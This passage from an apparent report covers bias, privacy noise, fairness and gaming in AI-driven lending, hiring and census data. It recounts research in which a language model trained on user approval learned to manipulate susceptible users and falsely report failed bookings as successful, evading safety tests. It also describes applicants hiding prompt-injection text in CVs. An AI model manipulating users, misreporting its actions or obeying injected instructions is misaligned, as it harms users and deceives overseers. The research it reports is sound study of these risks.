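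The more serious limitation is that the prompts were short and contained no company description or top-10% limit. They resemble the simple tests that models also passed in 2025. The results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the newer models would pass the realistic tests.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four other recent models on 210 CVs for jobs in India, with surnames from protected castes and tribes or from other groups. They found no significant difference between the groups on average, but some CVs that differed only in surname got very different scores. With the same two qualifications removed from both CVs, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Another model had a gap of the same size in favour of a protected surname. Roy and colleagues picked out these cases afterwards, so they don't show how often such gaps occur.

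The order of the CVs had a clearer effect. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's CV came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that CV came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the first position, so an employer cannot assume that the same position always has the advantage. The employer can compare each pair in both orders, or score candidates one at a time.

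## What privacy protections leave exposed, and whom their noise harms

Lenders and public agencies remove names from data to protect privacy, but the remaining details can still identify a person, just as the details left on a CV can reveal an applicant's race after an employer removes the name to prevent discrimination. Differential privacy gives a much stronger guarantee, but it relies on random noise, which distorts results for small groups far more than for large ones.

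### Removing names

Suppose a lender publishes its loan records without names but leaves in each borrower's postcode, birth date and sex. Anyone who has a voter roll with the same three details can match the two lists and put the names back. In a postcode area with 10,000 residents spread evenly over 80 years of birth, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so about 84% of residents have a combination that nobody else in the area shares. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, cites an estimate of 87% for real people, originally from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney.

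Replacing names with codes, or pseudonyms, leaves those details in place, and someone still holds the key that links the codes to people. The Dutch government used pseudonyms in SyRI (System Risk Indication), which searched for benefit, tax and labour fraud. An intermediary combined records from several agencies, replaced the names and citizen numbers with codes, and ran a risk model on the coded data. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged and passed those identities to government inspectors.

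In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI for violating the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas. Pseudonyms hid people's names during the analysis, but the purpose of the analysis was to find out whom to investigate, so the system could fail without anyone cracking the pseudonyms.

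### What differential privacy guarantees

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. No useful database can meet this standard. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) illustrates the problem with a parable in which a person's exact height is secret. If people already know that a woman is two inches shorter than the national average, publishing the average reveals her height, even if nobody ever measured her.

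Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, limits only what one person's record can change. Let M be a procedure that uses some randomness, such as training a model. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ by one person's record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that a woman's record is in the data, ε limits how sure the output can make them. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000. When δ is zero, researchers call the guarantee "pure".

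| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities (e^ε) | Most certain the attacker can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. But researchers often train models with ε at 8, where the formula alone guarantees very little. A policy brief from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research (2025) warns that the strength of the protection can vary wildly with the choice of ε, so an institution that announces "differential privacy" without giving its ε has told people little about how well they are protected. The ε values also add up across releases from the same data, so ten releases at 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1.

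The guarantee does not cover patterns across the population, so the lender in the earlier example could still refuse a woman with several recent credit applications. If 3,000 of 10,000 past borrowers like her defaulted, adding her record would change that 30% rate by at most 0.007 percentage points, so leaving it out would not have helped her.

Private training also does not hide a loan application from the lender, because a useful decision about the applicant has to depend on her own data. For the same reason, differential privacy could not have fixed SyRI.

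### Noise on small counts

To publish a count privately, an agency can add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise must have a scale of 1/ε, and its standard deviation is √2/ε. When ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people, whatever the size of the group.

| True count | Noise relative to the count |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14% |
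| 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 10 | 141% |

This noise is trivial for a town of 10,000, but for a group of 10 it has a 37% chance of pushing the figure to zero or below, or to 20 or above.

The same noise makes it harder to test for discrimination. Watson compares the noise with ordinary sampling error, which also grows as groups shrink, but more slowly. If a lender approves about half of a group of n applicants, the sampling error in the approval rate is 50/√n percentage points, and the privacy noise is 1,414/n points. With 10,000 applicants, the sampling error is 0.5 points and the privacy noise is 0.14. With 100 applicants, they are 5 and 14. The privacy noise exceeds the sampling error in any group smaller than about 800, so an auditor who sees only noisy totals could easily miss discrimination against a small minority. Meta's ad measurements, which also contain privacy noise, are also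 less reliable for small ads.

### Training a model privately

A neural network learns by making small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. For each record in a small batch, the computer calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the error on that record. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Records that the model predicts badly tend to have large gradients, so they influence the adjustment more.

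The standard private method, DP-SGD, makes two changes. It first shortens, or "clips", any gradient g that is longer than a limit C:

clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

It then adds random noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients. Clipping limits how much any one person can affect that sum, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

A training batch of 256 records might include three people from a small group. If the model already predicts the other 253 fairly well, their gradients might each have length 1, while those of the three have length 10. If the gradients within each group point the same way, the small group's gradients add up to length 30 and the others' to 253. Private training clips each gradient to a maximum length of 1, which reduces the small group's total to 3 and leaves the other at 253. It then adds the same amount of noise in every direction, which distorts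 the small group's total much more than the larger one.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first demonstrated the effect. In one test, they trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, about a twelfth as many as each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. Private training, with ε at 6.2, reached 77% and 98%. Accuracy on 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, so most of the drop came from combining them. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, attributes more of the effect to clipping.

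Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with people. A private model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. Another private model lost more accuracy on tweets in African-American English. Group size was not the only factor, since a private model that classified animal species still did well on reptiles, one of the rarer classes. In a digit-recognition test, larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap between digits but weakened the privacy guarantee. The tests are old, and the researchers created most of the imbalances.

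A newer study, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026), tested private versions of random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on the kind of data that lenders and agencies use. On a bank's marketing records, private training slightly improved accuracy for the large majority of customers, who had the unfavourable outcome. For those with the favourable outcome, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points among customers under 25 and by 35 points among older ones. A model that predicts the common outcome for almost everyone would produce this pattern.

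The gap between protected groups often narrowed under private training, but Suleymanov and colleagues attribute much of this to lower accuracy across groups. A fairness report that listed only the gaps would make this loss of accuracy look like progress.

### How fairness constraints can expose people

Training a model to improve either privacy or fairness can worsen the other. Researchers measure the privacy loss with membership inference, an attack in which someone tries to tell whether a person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, everyone in a data set about reoffending has a criminal history. The attacker gives the model a record and checks how well it predicts the known outcome. If the error is below some threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. The baseline for judging the attack is random guessing, which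 is right half the time.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran this attack with a separate threshold for each combination of protected group and outcome. They compared ordinary models with models trained to satisfy equalised odds by the penalty method of Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier. The table shows the decision-tree results for the law students who failed, from a data set of 16,672 records.

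| | White students who failed | Non-white students who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all records | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy on training records | 43.4% → 54.3% | 70.1% → 54.5% |
| Accuracy on new records | 10.8% → 11.8% | 28.6% → 23.3% |
| Success of the attack | 71.1% → 81.8% | 72.6% → 74.5% |

The constraint equalised accuracy on the training records, as intended. For white students who failed, accuracy rose by 11 points on those records but by only one point on new ones. The model had mostly memorised individual students instead of learning what predicts failure, and this made them easier to detect. Non-white students who failed lost accuracy and were slightly more exposed. The students whose privacy suffered most belonged to the racial majority, so a fairness constraint can expose any small subgroup that a model predicts badly.

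The attack figures are close to an upper limit, because Chang and Shokri chose the best thresholds using knowledge of the training data. The constraint did less harm with a simpler tree, which could not memorise much. With that tree, the constraint raised the attack's success on the white students who failed from 56% to 58%.

Adjusting thresholds after training avoided the memorisation. In a test on artificial data, it cut the attack's success on the most exposed subgroup from 64% to 55%. But it met the fairness condition by reducing accuracy for another subgroup from 86% to 48%, without improving predictions for the exposed one.

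A July 2026 audit by Suleymanov and colleagues shows that fairness methods do not always increase the risk. They tested five methods on ten versions of six real data sets, with three kinds of attack. Constrained training reduced the attacks' success in random forests, often by more than any other method, but did poorly in single decision trees, the model Chang and Shokri used for the result above. Reweighting gave small but fairly consistent reductions.

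The smallest groups were still the most exposed. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's influence on the model's predictions for its group is inversely proportional to the group's size. A record in a group of 50 therefore has ten times as much influence as one in a group of 500.

Private training brought the attacks close to random guessing for most groups, but not all. In the COMPAS data, one under-represented group lost up to 49 points of accuracy at ε = 3 and ε = 5. At ε = 5, its privacy risk also stayed above the audit's target under all five fairness methods.

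Even these comparisons may understate the differences between groups, because they average over many records. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, tested each record separately, with its own threshold. For one image model, they found that private training reduced the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 4.9 points to 3.5, whereas under older methods it had appeared to widen the gap slightly. They narrowed the gap further by setting a different clipping limit for each group. The groups with the largest gradients tend to leak the most, but the model often predicts them worst too, so a tighter limit could make its predictions for them even less accurate.

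### Can a model be both private and fair?

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that the strictest versions of the two goals are incompatible. If a training procedure guarantees both pure differential privacy and exact equal opportunity, its model can be no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

*Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) traces the conflict between exact fairness and pure differential privacy to models that a fair procedure must never choose. Suppose the data contain two groups of four people who all repaid, and a model approves three people in each group. If one approved person in the second group is replaced with someone the model refuses, it approves 75% of one group and 50% of the other. A procedure that guarantees exact fairness must then never choose the model. But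 pure differential privacy with ε at 0.1 requires the procedure to choose it at least 90% as often as before the replacement. Both requirements can hold only if the procedure never chose the model on the original data either. Repeating the argument rules out every model except those that remain fair whatever the data, such as one that refuses everyone.

The original proof appears to contain an error, according to *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), but the result is correct. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Sushant Agarwal proved a stronger version that covers any population and applies even when the fairness constraint permits a limited gap between groups. The 2021 paper also describes populations in which exact equal opportunity makes a useful model impossible even without any privacy requirement.

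*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that the theorem does not apply when δ is above zero, because the procedure can then have a tiny chance of choosing a model on one data set and no chance of choosing it on a neighbouring one. Most private training already sets δ above zero. How much accuracy this leaves has to be measured. Watson reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler, who predicted incomes from US census records with ε at 0.1 and measured the gap in selection rates between groups.

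| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no constraints | 84.1% | 13.1 points |
| Neural network, private and fair | 83.0% | 4.8 points |
| Logistic regression, no constraints | 83.8% | 15.8 points |
| Logistic regression, private and fair | 74.9% | 0.3 points |

The neural network lost about one percentage point of accuracy but gained strong privacy and a much smaller gap. The logistic regression, a simpler model, nearly closed the gap but was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which is correct for about three quarters of the people in this data set.

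Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, likewise found that accepting lower overall accuracy can allow good fairness under strict privacy. More data also helps. Mangold and colleagues proved in 2023 that the difference in fairness between a private model and an ordinary one shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, as Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*

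Nichani and colleagues' own work shows that noise can widen a gap, narrow it or leave it alone, depending on the data. They measure how easily a model can tell two outcomes apart within a group. Suppose each applicant has a single score. If the average scores of repayers and defaulters are a distance d apart, the scores vary around each average with variance v, and the noise has variance η², the measure is:

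separation = d² / (8(v + η²))

The two invented cases below compare no noise with a noise variance of 1.

| | Separation without noise | Separation with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, group A (d = 8, v = 4) | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Case 1, group B (d = 2, v = 0.3) | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| Case 2, group A (d = 4, v = 4) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Case 2, group B (d = 2, v = 0.25) | 2.00 | 0.40 |

In the first case, noise turns a small gap into a large one, because group B's repayers and defaulters had similar scores and could be told apart only because those scores varied little. In the second case, the gap disappears. Nichani and colleagues call some results of this kind "free fairness", because a model with noise can have a smaller gap than one without it at the same overall accuracy. But here the gap closes through levelling down, because the noise makes both groups harder to classify and reduces the separation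 between group B's repayers and defaulters by four fifths.

On the same census income data, with sex as the protected attribute, noise had little effect on the gap. The analysis covers noise added to the data rather than during training, and it assumes a separate model for each group and equal numbers of people with each outcome. An institution can use the analysis as an early warning, but still has to measure each group's accuracy after private training.

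### Noise in the US census

Public agencies use census figures to distribute money and plan services, and lenders use them to estimate applicants' race. Subtracting one exact figure from another can reveal information about an individual. If one table counts 1,204 disabled residents in a district and another counts 1,203 in the same district excluding one street, that street has one disabled resident. The Census Bureau therefore used differential privacy for the 2020 census.

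The decision started a long dispute. According to boyd and Sarathy, who studied it through fieldwork, the change left people who rely on the data unable to judge the data's quality. It also exposed limitations that census figures had always had, which damaged trust in the bureau.

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. In the order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the department presents accuracy and objectivity as its main aims. It tells the agencies to prefer "coarsening" (publishing broader categories or areas) and to withhold figures only as a last resort.

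The ban covers much more than differential privacy. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, lists 15 kinds of affected data, including all tables from the 2020 census and from the American Community Survey, which protects people partly by swapping households' records. The Data Rescue Project's *The Government Just Banned Math (only mildly hyperbolic)* includes his list and reports that the department intends the policy to be retroactive, though how it will treat existing data is unclear. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that the public may get less data for redrawing electoral districts. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that census officials have since conceded that they will not be able to publish some data.

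Small groups would gain little from the change. With noise, a community of 10 people might appear in the tables as 3 or 22. Coarsening merges it into a larger category, and if the bureau withholds the figure, the community does not appear at all. A city cannot use any of these tables to find out whether such a community receives its share of a service.

The harm from noise also depends on how accurate the original figures were. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed and his co-authors studied Title I, a federal programme that funds school districts with many children from low-income families. They simulated how ordinary errors in the poverty estimates would change the allocation, then added noise from a differentially private method. The ordinary errors misallocated far more money than the noise did and particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

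This result arises partly because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an estimate of 1,000 poor children in a district has a standard error of 100. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 14 raises the total error only to 101. In a district with 20 poor children and a standard error of 10, the same noise raises the total error to 17. Noise that has little effect on the national total can therefore matter a great deal to a small district.

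Nobody knows the true number of poor children in each district, so Steed and colleagues simulated the errors by drawing random values around the official estimates. In *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, Cui, Gong and colleagues criticised this method and its probability model but agreed that errors in official data can seriously affect policy. In their reply, Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023) called their critics' proposed alternative a valuable improvement. The size of the losses from data error is therefore less certain than their existence.

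Steed and his co-authors also found that changing the funding policy could reduce the unequal effects of both data error and privacy noise. For example, a rule that cuts off all money below a certain number of poor children turns a small error into a large loss. Basing the allocation on a five-year average would cut independent yearly errors by more than half, whether they came from the survey or the privacy protection.

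## Manipulation by systems and gaming by applicants

Privacy protections do not stop a lending app from steering a borrower into a bad loan, or an applicant from tricking the lender. Developers try to prevent steering with safety training and filters, and institutions often respond to gaming by raising the approval threshold, but both remedies can backfire.

### Why manipulation is hard to rule out

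A designer who wants to forbid manipulation first has to define it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that definitions draw on four ideas: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper focuses on systems that manipulate people without being designed to. An example is a lending app that chooses which message each borrower sees and is rewarded for every loan taken out.

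A lending app has an incentive to influence borrowers if doing so raises its reward. For example, a message can convince a borrower that a loan is affordable, and the app is rewarded when the borrower takes the loan. The developer could try to remove this incentive by penalising any influence on people's beliefs, but the same constraint would make a mathematics tutor useless, because a tutor has to change what pupils believe. Checking the reward for such incentives is also not enough, because a language model can copy manipulative tactics from its training text.

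Intent separates a systematic pattern of behaviour from an accident. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if the system can be understood as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. This definition does not imply that the system is conscious, and it does not excuse the designers. Intent is hard to measure because the proposed tests depend on what the system predicts each action will achieve, and language models do not store these predictions in a form people can easily read.

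Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. People who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A rule against covertness would have to specify whether people must know that a system is at work, how its developer trained it, or why it chose a particular message. Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable, because the question prompts some to say yes. Banning false statements would not be enough either, because true statements can also manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real plane crashes to keep you off a plane.

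To measure harm, a designer has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. Suppose a borrower takes out a loan through a lending app to buy something, and ends up $150 worse off than if she had not borrowed at all. If she would otherwise have gone to a payday lender and lost $300, the app saved her $150. If she would otherwise have postponed the purchase, the app cost her $150. A designer who writes a constraint against harm has to choose one of these comparisons, and the choice is partly a value judgement.

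### Training a model on users' approval

Developers can avoid defining good behaviour by asking users to rate a system's answers and training it to earn better ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model can learn from this training. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users. The simulated users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process.

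The users sought therapy-style support, help with a booking, advice about a risky action, or answers to political questions. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement. It also learned to report that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, because users reacted badly when told of an error and could not otherwise see the failure.

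In these tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a small minority of users do so. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some descriptions hinted that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the same result occurred without such hints.

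These invented approval rates show why training favours this behaviour.

| Model's behaviour | Approval from the other 98% | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2% only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting gets the highest approval, but it raises the average by only 1.4 points, so a developer who watches the average would see a slightly more popular product.

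### Safeguards that hid the problem or changed its form

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

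The tests were poor at finding the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original model, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

The other remedy used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced bad behaviour, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

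In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided reporting the error, and was harder for the judge to recognise as a problem. A public agency could face the same difficulty with an assistant that files benefit claims. If a filing fails but the assistant tells the claimant that everything is fine, the claimant will be satisfied that day and may discover the missed deadline weeks later.

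Reading the trained model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check. When Williams and colleagues had the model write it out, the text almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large. But all the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with risky actions was unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, though they cannot show how common it is in real products.

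### Experiments with real people

Later studies have tested whether manipulative systems affect real people. In a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 233 participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. In the financial decisions, participants moved towards a harmful option 36% of the time with a neutral assistant and 62% of the time with one that had a hidden incentive to steer them. The researchers gave the assistant this incentive, so the experiment does not show how a system comes to manipulate people.

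*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that assistants with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. It uses that change in belief to test a safeguard, an interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation. The interface directly targets the covertness of the manipulation, but the measured changes are short-term, so they provide little evidence of whether a person would later sign a loan agreement.

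### Explanations that win trust for a biased model

Institutions often explain a complicated model's decisions to show that the model is trustworthy. A common method is to fit a short set of rules that reproduces the model's decisions as closely as possible. Fidelity is the share of decisions that the rules reproduce.

Rules can have high fidelity to a model without using the same information. Suppose a lender's model refuses all 500 applicants from group B and approves all 500 from group A. If 490 members of B and 10 members of A have short credit histories, the rule "refuse people with short credit histories" reproduces 980 of the 1,000 decisions, a fidelity of 98%, without using group membership.

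In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations mislead people. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. It did not use previous jail terms or missed court dates, the two factors that law students in a survey most wanted such a model to consider. They then wrote three explanations of the model, each with a fidelity of at least 97%.

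Each of 41 law students saw either the model itself or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentioned race and gender | Mentioned jail terms and missed court dates | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four factors | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | No | No | 70% |
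| An explanation with only the two wanted factors | No | Yes | 88% |

Most students accepted the biased model when the explanation left out race and gender, even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed only correlations. Only about ten students read each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 88%.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Of six other students who could do this, only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that the remedy works, but the idea is sound because it lets people choose what to check. An institution that only has to provide an accurate-looking summary can choose one that hides the problem.

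### Manipulative design in credit, work and benefits

Companies have long manipulated people without using learning systems. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Credit Karma, a credit-score app, of telling users they were "pre-approved" for credit offers. Almost a third of those who then applied were refused. According to the commission, the company's own experiments had shown that people clicked more often when told they were "pre-approved" than when told their odds were "excellent". Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million.

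The New York Times reported in 2017 that when drivers tried to stop work, Uber's app urged them to continue by telling them how close they were to an earnings target. Many low-paid Americans receive a benefit, the earned income tax credit, by filing a tax return. In 2022 Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, agreed to pay $141 million after US states accused it of steering people who could have filed for free into paying.

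People designed the tactics in all three cases. The cases show that borrowers, workers and people claiming tax credits face manipulative design, but they do not show a learning system discovering such tactics by itself, as the models did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Credit Karma's experiments come closest, because repeatedly keeping whichever wording gets more clicks is a simple form of training on user feedback.

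### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The second ban does not require a deceptive technique, so it could cover a lender whose system finds people in desperate debt and offers them ruinous loans.

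Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban on manipulative techniques also requires that the system appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An app that tricks a borrower into paying a €5 fee would probably fall below the harm threshold, though consumer law might still forbid the trick. If the app leads her to take out a loan and she loses her home as a result, the harm is clearly significant, but a regulator still has to show that the technique changed her decision.

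The Act covers systems that have the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so a company cannot escape it merely by denying any intent to distort choices. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to a tactic that a model learned by itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written about the draft law, proposes the test of intent described above, which is based on systematic planning by the system and does not require human-like reasoning. It also warns that covertness is a useful but unreliable sign of manipulation.

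Personalisation makes proof even harder. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that courts can no longer ask how a reasonable person would react to an advertisement aimed at one individual at one moment. A company may generate so many versions that it cannot recover the one a particular customer saw.

The AI Act's bans on manipulation have applied since February 2025. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026. No authority appears to have announced a penalty for manipulation yet. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that on December 2, Article 5 gained new bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies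 that breach the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The new bans will probably be easier to enforce than the ones on manipulation, because a regulator can identify the forbidden material without proving what went on in someone's mind.

### When applicants respond to the rules

People who face an automated decision also try to influence it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that even creditworthy Americans routinely take artificial steps to improve their credit scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period. They write an applicant's choice as:

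payoff = f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's true data and x′ is the data she presents. The decision f is 1 if the lender approves her and 0 if it refuses. c is the cost of the change as a share of what approval is worth to her. She changes her data only if this turns a refusal into an approval and costs less than approval is worth.

Suppose a loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and each extra point on a credit score costs $50 to obtain without making repayment any more likely. Applicants would then pay for up to 10 extra points to get the loan. The lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 60.

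| True score | Qualified | Outcome with a cutoff of 60 | Outcome with a cutoff of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | No | Refused (gaming would cost $600) | Refused |
| 55 | No | Approved after spending $250 | Refused (gaming would cost $750) |
| 62 | Yes | Approved at no cost | Approved after spending $400 |
| 68 | Yes | Approved at no cost | Approved after spending $100 |
| 75 | Yes | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

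With a cutoff of 60, unqualified people with true scores above 50 can get a loan by gaming their scores. Raising the cutoff to 70 keeps them out and makes the lender's decisions accurate again. But qualified people with true scores between 60 and 70 now have to game their scores too, and someone with a score of 62 spends four fifths of what the loan is worth to her.

Milli and colleagues call the average cost that qualified people would have to pay for approval the "social burden". They prove that any cutoff more accurate than the one a lender would use if nobody gamed the system also raises the social burden. A lender can choose a cutoff in between, such as 65, which would approve some people with true scores from 55 to 60 but require no qualified person to spend more than $250.

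### Why stricter cutoffs hurt some groups more

Gaming a score takes money, time and information, and some groups have less of these than others. In the example, suppose that group A still pays $50 per point but group B pays $100, so it is worthwhile for group B's members to add at most five points. Suppose also that qualified people in both groups have true scores spread evenly from 60 to 100.

| Cutoff | Group A wrongly approved | Group B wrongly refused | Social burden, group A | Social burden, group B |
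|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | True scores 55–60 | Nobody | $15.63 | $31.25 |
| 67 | True scores 57–60 | True scores 60–62 | $30.63 | $61.25 |
| 70 | Nobody | True scores 60–65 | $62.50 | $125.00 |

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. If a lender must use one rule for both groups, then under any sensible rule, anyone wrongly approved comes from the group with lower costs and anyone wrongly refused comes from the group with higher costs, even if the lender knows everyone's costs exactly. Separate cutoffs of 70 for A and 65 for B would remove both kinds of error, but the law generally forbids them when the groups differ by race or sex.

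A stricter cutoff can widen the gap in burden between groups even when everyone needs the same effort or money to gain a point. This happens if qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. For example, qualified non-native speakers might score lower if an employer counts grammatical mistakes in applications. Milli and colleagues examined the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used and found that, among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Under a simple assumption about what it takes to raise a score, every increase in the cutoff widened the gap in burden between them.

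Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing a disadvantaged group's costs can hurt the people the subsidy is meant to help. In one example, features range from 0 to 1, and the true standard is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B. Without a subsidy, the institution's best cutoff is about 0.40, which classifies everyone in B correctly. If it can subsidize group B, its best plan is to cover 44% of the group's costs and raise the cutoff to about 0.55.

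The institution now rejects qualified members of B with features between 0.30 and 0.35. It still approves those just above that range, but their cost, even after the subsidy, rises from about half the value of approval to nearly all of it. Members of A face the higher cutoff without a subsidy. The institution gains, but no one in either group is better off.

An institution can avoid this result by offering the subsidy without making its decisions stricter. It can also drop a feature that is expensive for applicants and adds little accuracy, as Milli and colleagues suggest a university might do with standardised tests. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) describes a case in which an institution changes the weights in its objective, admits more qualified people from the disadvantaged group and discourages gaming, with only a slight loss to itself.

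All these results come from theory or from data with assumed costs. Neither Milli and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues observed applicants changing their data, and both models assume that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to do so. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

### Hidden text in CVs

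Hiring provides some direct evidence of gaming. A language model that screens CVs reads text extracted from a file, which can include text that a human reader would not see. An applicant can use hidden text to instruct the model to recommend them, which is a form of "prompt injection", or to list extra skills and experience.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the study. Its detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%. In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text consisted of keywords or qualifications, with no instructions to the model. Hidden keywords were already appearing in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, because they also work on older software that searches for particular words.

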